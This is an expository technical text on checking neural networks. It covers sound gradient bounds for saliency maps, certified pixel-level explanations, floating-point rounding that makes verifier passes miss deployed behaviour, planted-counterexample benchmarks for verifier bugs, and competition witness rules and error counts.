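Many saliency maps are based on the gradient, which measures how fast a score or margin changes as each input value changes. A checker can bound a gradient soundly in much the same way as an output. By the chain rule, the gradient of a ReLU network combines its weights with the slopes of its ReLUs. A stable ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1 throughout the region, and an unstable one has a slope somewhere in [0, 1]. Carrying these intervals backwards through the layers gives an interval for each input value that contains its component of the gradient at every point in the region where the gradient exists.

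For the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − 0.25·x2, this gives [−1, 1] for x1 and exactly −0.25 for x2. Moving x1 by at most 1 therefore lowers the margin by at most 1, and moving x2 by at most 1 lowers it by at most 0.25. The margin stays at or above 1.5 − 1 − 0.25 = 0.25, which settles the earlier query that direct interval bounds on the margin left undecided.

The same example shows that a saliency map can be unstable. At the original input, where software takes both ReLU slopes to be 0, the gradient is 0 for x1 and −0.25 for x2, so the map ranks x2 as more important. At x1 = 0.2 the gradient for x1 is −1 and the ranking reverses, though the prediction does not change. These two runs refute the claim that the ranking is constant on the region. If x1 ranges over [0.2, 1] instead, both ReLUs are stable, the gradient for x1 is exactly −1, and the claim passes.

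For large image classifiers, most published guarantees of this kind rely on randomized smoothing instead of bounds computed layer by layer. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues review earlier results that give one number for a whole image in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Some set a lower limit on how many of the k most important pixels remain among the top k when the image changes slightly. Others limit how far or how fast the map of pixel importance can change. A single number does not show which pixels are stable, and a few unstable pixels can change it a lot.

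Their own method gives a result for each pixel. It first labels the top K percent of pixels in the saliency map 1 and the rest 0. It then makes 100 copies of the image with random noise added, recomputes the map and labels for each copy, and counts the labels at each pixel. If the counts are strong enough evidence that a pixel gets the same label in more than 75 percent of all possible noisy copies, the method certifies that label. Otherwise it abstains. A pixel labeled 1 in 80 of the 100 copies would not qualify, because a count that high would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time if the true share were exactly 75 percent.

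The certified labels 1 and 0 are both passes, the first for the claim that the pixel stays in the top K percent and the second for the claim that it stays out. An abstention is an unknown, and the method has no fail verdict. Like other smoothing certificates, these have a small probability of error (0.1 percent in the experiments), and they cover the majority label over noisy copies of the image, not the map that a user computes from a single image.

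The certified radius was usually 0.10 in straight-line distance. An ImageNet photograph at the size used has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1 and all change equally, a distance of 0.10 allows each to change by about 0.00026, or a fifteenth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Values can change more if only a few of them change.

Anani and colleagues applied the method to 12 ways of computing saliency maps and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. At the level of input pixels, RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes, had the highest share of certified pixels. LRP, which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules, came second. Most of the other methods that pass signals backwards, including the plain gradient, had almost no certified pixels.

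A map can have a high share of certified pixels and still be uninformative. In another test, the researchers combined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in that class's photograph. When they computed plain gradients at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 instead of at the input, nearly all pixels were certified, but the important ones were no more likely than chance to lie in the right photograph. The maps had almost the same grid-like pattern whatever the image. A method that returned one fixed map for every image would have all its pixels certified.

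## Implementation errors and floating-point arithmetic

The guarantees described so far, for predictions and for explanations, concern a classifier that computes with exact real numbers. Computers normally keep only a limited number of digits and round after every operation, and programs contain bugs. Three computations can therefore disagree about the same network:

- The real-number model is the function f that the network's weights define in exact arithmetic. The soundness proof for abstract interpretation is about this function.
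- The checker's computation produces the bounds L and U on the margin. It runs on a computer, so it has rounding errors of its own.
- The deployed program is the software and hardware that classifies inputs in actual use.

### How the order of a sum changes its result

A floating-point number resembles scientific notation in binary, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but only the even ones between 2^53 and 2^54. The computer therefore has to round 2^53 + 1, and under the usual rule it gets 2^53. As a result,

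(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

The result of a floating-point calculation can depend on how many digits the format keeps. Evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives the exact answer, 1, in double precision but 0 in single precision. Single precision is the 32-bit format that PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine learning libraries, use by default.

Suppose a classifier's margin is 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 − 0.5. In the real-number model the margin is 0.5, so the intended class wins. A program that adds from left to right gets −0.5, so the rival wins.

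A layer of a real network adds hundreds of products, and the network's definition doesn't fix the order. A graphics processor divides such a sum among many small units and can combine their results in different orders. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations done by someone else, also lists scheduling and the merging of operations as sources of variation. The same program can therefore return slightly different scores for the same image on two runs.

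### Outward rounding

Rounding can also make a checker's bounds wrong. If the true minimum of a margin is slightly below 0 and the checker rounds its lower bound up to a positive number, it returns a false pass.

Outward rounding prevents this. After each operation, the checker rounds the lower end of the interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. For 2^53 + 1 this gives [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and subtracting 2^53 leaves [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1. The margin in the example then lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so the verdict is unknown. The bounds are looser but remain sound for the real-number model.

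DeepZ and DeepPoly both allow for rounding in this way, but many other verifiers did not in 2020. That year, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that the resulting errors could be exploited. The paper studied MIPVerify, which passes each query to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Gurobi computes in floating point and is not designed to reproduce exact arithmetic.

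Jia and Rinard took MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks and darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the prediction robust. They then found the permitted image with the lowest margin and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors pushed the margin below 0. They found misclassified images this way for all five of the PyTorch convolution implementations they tested, on CPUs and GPUs, even though MIPVerify had reported that no such images existed.

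The networks in this experiment were not built to mislead a checker, and Jia and Rinard prove that every continuous classifier has regions of this kind if it is robust around at least one image and doesn't give every image the same class. If we gradually slide a region on which the class is robust towards an image of another class, the smallest margin on the region changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but smaller than the program's rounding error. A pass there is correct for the real-number model, but the program may still misclassify an image in the region.

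### Bounds that miss the deployed program's output

Szász and colleagues prove that a checker can round outward at every step and still produce an interval that excludes the deployed program's output. Suppose the checker computes the sum above in the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. No step needs rounding, so the interval is [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but not the 0 that the program gets by adding in the other order. For the margin with the extra −0.5, the checker computes L = 0.5 and returns pass, although the program's margin is −0.5.

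A checker that used exact arithmetic would return the same pass. Its calculation would be correct, but it would apply to the real-number model instead of the program.

The propositions concern sums of fixed numbers. Every network layer contains sums, so the problem carries over to whole networks. For intervals with outward rounding:

- The interval contains the exact sum, whatever order the checker uses.
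- If the checker adds in the order that gives the program's lowest possible result, its lower bound also holds for the program. The same is true of the upper bound and the highest result.
- If the program may add in any order, there are numbers and a checking order for which the interval misses one of the program's possible results. This is true for every fixed rounding rule in the standard for floating-point arithmetic.
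- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and neither does adding them by decreasing absolute value.

The order of addition can change a floating-point sum. Adding 2^53, 3 and −2^53 from largest to smallest gives 4, because 2^53 + 3 rounds to 2^53 + 4. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 3. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard in general, like a similar ordering problem.

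More precise domains have the same problem. When every input is a fixed number, DeepPoly and CROWN evaluate the sum with ordinary interval arithmetic. Zonotopes give slightly wider intervals, but Szász and colleagues prove that these can also miss a possible result.

### Tests on eight verifiers

Szász and colleagues tested whether this affects existing tools by making MNIST networks whose predictions depend on the precision or on the order of operations. One of these networks, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time, and 0.11 percent when it processed them one at a time.

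They ran eight verifiers on these networks, in ten configurations overall: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A verifier that covers every deployment should not return pass for any of the 100 test images, since each network misbehaves under some precision or order.

| What the network's behaviour depends on | Configurations that returned at least one pass |
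|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of operations, easiest test | 0 of 10 |
| Order of operations, intermediate test | 6 of 10 |
| Order of operations, hardest test | 10 of 10 |

DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two verifiers built on them returned no passes on the intermediate test. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the methods don't guarantee it.

The results on the hardest test are less alarming than they look because none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the wrong behaviour. The passes there conflict with an order of operations that is possible but was not observed. The networks in the precision test and the intermediate test did misbehave in real environments. All these networks were designed to mislead, so the table doesn't show how often a pass is wrong for ordinary networks. The results matter most to someone who uses a verifier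 to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger.

The comparison includes an earlier test network by Zombori and colleagues, which targets rounding errors inside the checker. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all rely on some form of optimisation, returned false passes on this network, while DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN did not. Protecting against a checker's own rounding errors therefore doesn't protect against differences in deployment.

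### When a pass carries over to the program

A pass also holds for the deployed program if the program always adds in the same order, and the checker computes its bounds in that order with the same precision and rounding rules. This requires a fixed and fully known environment. Developers can get one by using libraries that always perform operations in the same order, but *TAO* notes that these take considerable engineering work and slow the program down. Tools such as FPRev can work out the order a given system uses.

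Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the format in which developers commonly exchange networks, leaves out too many implementation details for this kind of checking. Some researchers therefore check the network's code, which is usually written in C. In the tests by Manino and colleagues described earlier, general-purpose software verifiers settled only a small share of queries about such code.

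Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of addition. It stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256, so sums are exact in any order unless a result becomes too large to store. Rounding occurs only when the program converts an input or multiplies two numbers, and a checker can add a known limit on this error to its bounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative, and Jia and Rinard recommend quantized (low-precision) networks for the same reason. The developer then has to deploy the fixed-point or quantized version, and a pass for the original network doesn't automatically apply to it.

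A checker can also allow for the worst possible rounding error. If a program adds n products w_i·x_i in any order and rounds each result to the nearest number, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the total error to about

n · u · (sum of |w_i·x_i|)

where u is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double precision. Suppose that a classifier's margin is a single weighted sum of 784 pixels and that the absolute values of the products add up to at most 100. The error in single precision is then at most about 0.005, so a pass with L = 0.01 holds for every order. For the margin 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 − 0.5, the limit is about 8, and the verdict changes from pass to unknown.

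In a deep network, this allowance passes through every later layer, where it can grow like any other loss of precision. The formula also assumes that the program computes the sum term by term. Some fast convolution methods, such as Winograd's, rearrange the calculation further and have larger errors. Szász and colleagues expect practical checkers to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation.

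### Planting counterexamples to find bugs

Programming errors can make a checker unsound even for the real-number model. They are hard to notice because often nobody knows the right answer to a difficult query. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a pass on every query about vision transformers. No entrant could refute any of these queries, so no other result contradicted Marabou. Its passes later proved unreliable because of a problem in how it used an external solver.

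Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on queries with known answers. They planted counterexamples by training small networks to misclassify a chosen point near the edge of each input region and to classify the rest of the region correctly. They kept the margin of misclassification small because attacks find large violations more easily. In the two models they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, while the regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

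They then attacked the finished networks with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second set of attacks. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that survived both, which are spread over 26 networks with nine designs. Another 260 queries have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't score well by always answering "fail".

Any pass on one of the 206 queries is a false verdict. Three of the four verifiers tested returned such passes:

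- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, each returned ten false passes on networks with average pooling when they split on the signs of units.
- The 2023 version of Marabou returned 29, ten on a network with the tanh activation function and 19 on vision transformers.
- PyRAT returned none, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou, but these two could not run the transformer queries.

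The first of these bugs was in the handling of average pooling and had nothing to do with rounding. An average pooling layer replaces each block of neighbouring values with their average, and the blocks overlap if each one starts before the previous one ends. auto_LiRPA, the bound library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share, treated every block as starting where the previous one ended. For overlapping blocks it therefore bounded a different function from the one in the network, without warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect that the bug in their verifier comes from its connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

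The two verifiers returned the same false passes because they shared a library. Competitions largely depend on one tool exposing another's mistakes, which works less well when the tools share code.

A clean result on SoundnessBench is weaker evidence that a verifier is sound than a false pass is that it has a bug. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When they made all the bounds too narrow by a chosen fraction, no false pass appeared until that fraction reached between 26 and 50 percent, depending on the network and the tool. When they made the verifiers discard random subproblems without checking them, at least 38 percent had to be discarded before the benchmark revealed the error. Smaller bugs of these kinds could go unnoticed on the four networks in the experiment.

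Developers can also build checks for bugs into the verifier itself. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds it computed. A value outside the bounds proves that something is wrong.

### Deciding whether a witness counts

Running the network on the witness should be enough to confirm a fail, but in the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found witnesses that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first with no tolerance for numerical differences and then with a tolerance of 10^−6.

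The tolerance raised the number of errors in the main track from 62 to 495. According to the published counts, all 433 additional errors were passes that had previously counted as correct, and 382 of them came from the sampling tool SobolBox. For example, a pass is correct if the smallest margin on a region is 0.0000005, but with the tolerance, the input with that margin counts as a violation, so the pass counts as wrong.

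Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The organisers run each witness in a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and apply two tests:

- The input has to lie exactly within the region, with no tolerance. If a pixel may be at most 0.55, a witness with 0.5500001 is invalid.
- The output should violate the property exactly. If it does so only when the organisers allow an error of up to 10^−4, the witness goes into a separate class. The tool still gets full points, but the witness can't be used to mark another tool's pass as wrong.

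Two tools can therefore both earn points for opposite verdicts on the same query, although one verdict must be false for the real-number model. The organisers accept this compromise because a tool could otherwise lose 150 points over small differences in arithmetic.

The rules can't settle every close case, because the reference program also rounds. For example, the margin ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x) is the distance between 3x and 1. Let d be the double-precision number closest to 1/3, which is slightly below 1/3, and let x range over [0, d]. The exact margin is at least 2^−54, so the property holds. But at x = d, a double-precision program rounds 3x to 1 and computes a margin of 0. A reference run in double precision would therefore confirm d as a witness and mark a correct pass as wrong.

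### The error counts of 2026

The organisers publish one count per tool for the main track. It combines incorrect verdicts with fails that lack a valid witness.

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
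| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The count includes passes that another tool refuted with a valid witness and fails reported with an invalid witness. The passes are false, but the fails may still be correct. The tool may even have found a real violation and written it down incorrectly.

The last-minute bug in Agate's counterexample output is an error of this kind. The results fit the developer's account, because all of Agate's 254 correct verdicts are passes. So most of the 955 are probably unsupported fails, though the published total doesn't separate them from false passes.

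The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT in both years. If the listing is right, the increase from 5 errors in 2025 (without tolerance) to 94 in 2026 came from the new benchmarks, the new witness rules or the test environment, not from changes to the tool. The error count could therefore depend as much on the queries as on the tool's reliability.

PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright and vibecheck don't appear in the error table. Vibecheck, which two developers built with Claude Code, is the most surprising of the five. It came a close second, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0.

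The clean record is direct evidence that vibecheck's 1,161 fails are correct, because the organisers ran the witnesses themselves. The evidence for its 1,947 passes is weaker, because a false pass counts as correct unless another tool refutes it with an accepted witness. No tool refuted any of them, although the competition included queries with deliberately hidden violations. A verifier that often returned false passes would probably have been caught on some of these. The result shows that a small team using an AI programming tool can build a competitive verifier, but the code may still contain bugs. One tool is also too few to compare the reliability of AI-written and hand-written verifiers.

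### Proofs that another program can check

For a pass, the counterpart of a witness is a proof certificate, which records why every part of the region is safe. A separate program checks each step. This program doesn't have to search for a proof or choose where to split the region, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to inspect.

The margin 2.6 − a − b from the discussion of branch and bound shows what a certificate contains. There a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1], and two splits divided the region into three pieces. On the piece where both ReLUs have inputs of at least 0, a + b equals 2·x1. A violation would require

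2.6 ≤ 2·x1

The input region requires x1 ≤ 1. Multiplying this inequality by 2 and combining it with the other inequality gives 2.6 ≤ 2, which is false, so the piece contains no violation. The certificate only needs to store the multiplier 2 and the inequalities it applies to. Whenever a set of linear inequalities can't all hold, there are multipliers that produce such a contradiction. The other two pieces have similar entries.

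The checking program then has three tasks:

1. It confirms that the pieces cover the whole region, which means that both halves of every split are present.
2. It confirms that every inequality is valid on its piece, including the linear bounds on any ReLU whose sign is still open.
3. It adds up the inequalities with the given multipliers and confirms the contradiction.

If the program that checks the certificate uses exact fractions, rounding errors in the verifier can't make it accept a false pass. At worst, they make a multiplier slightly wrong, so the program finds no contradiction and rejects the certificate.

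Certificates are large and slow to check mainly because proofs can have many pieces. Suppose a proof has 50,000 pieces and needs 3,000 multipliers for each, about three per ReLU in a network with 1,000 units. The certificate then contains 150 million numbers, and the program has to check all of them. Certificates for the hardest queries may be far larger, because of the exponential growth discussed under completeness.

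Existing methods of producing proofs are also limited because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, each works with a specific verifier, so they can't test most independently developed tools. Ladner and colleagues cite research on proof production from 2022 to 2026, but the competition does not yet require proofs.

Developers could instead prove once that the checker's program is correct, so that individual passes need no certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites one such tool, a formally verified robustness certifier. Developers would have to extend the proof whenever they changed the program, for example to support another type of layer.

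A certificate checked in exact arithmetic proves a pass only for the real-number model. For the margin 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 − 0.5, it would prove a value of 0.5 even if rounding makes the deployed program return −0.5. An auditor can test a fail directly by running the deployed program on the witness, several times if its results vary.
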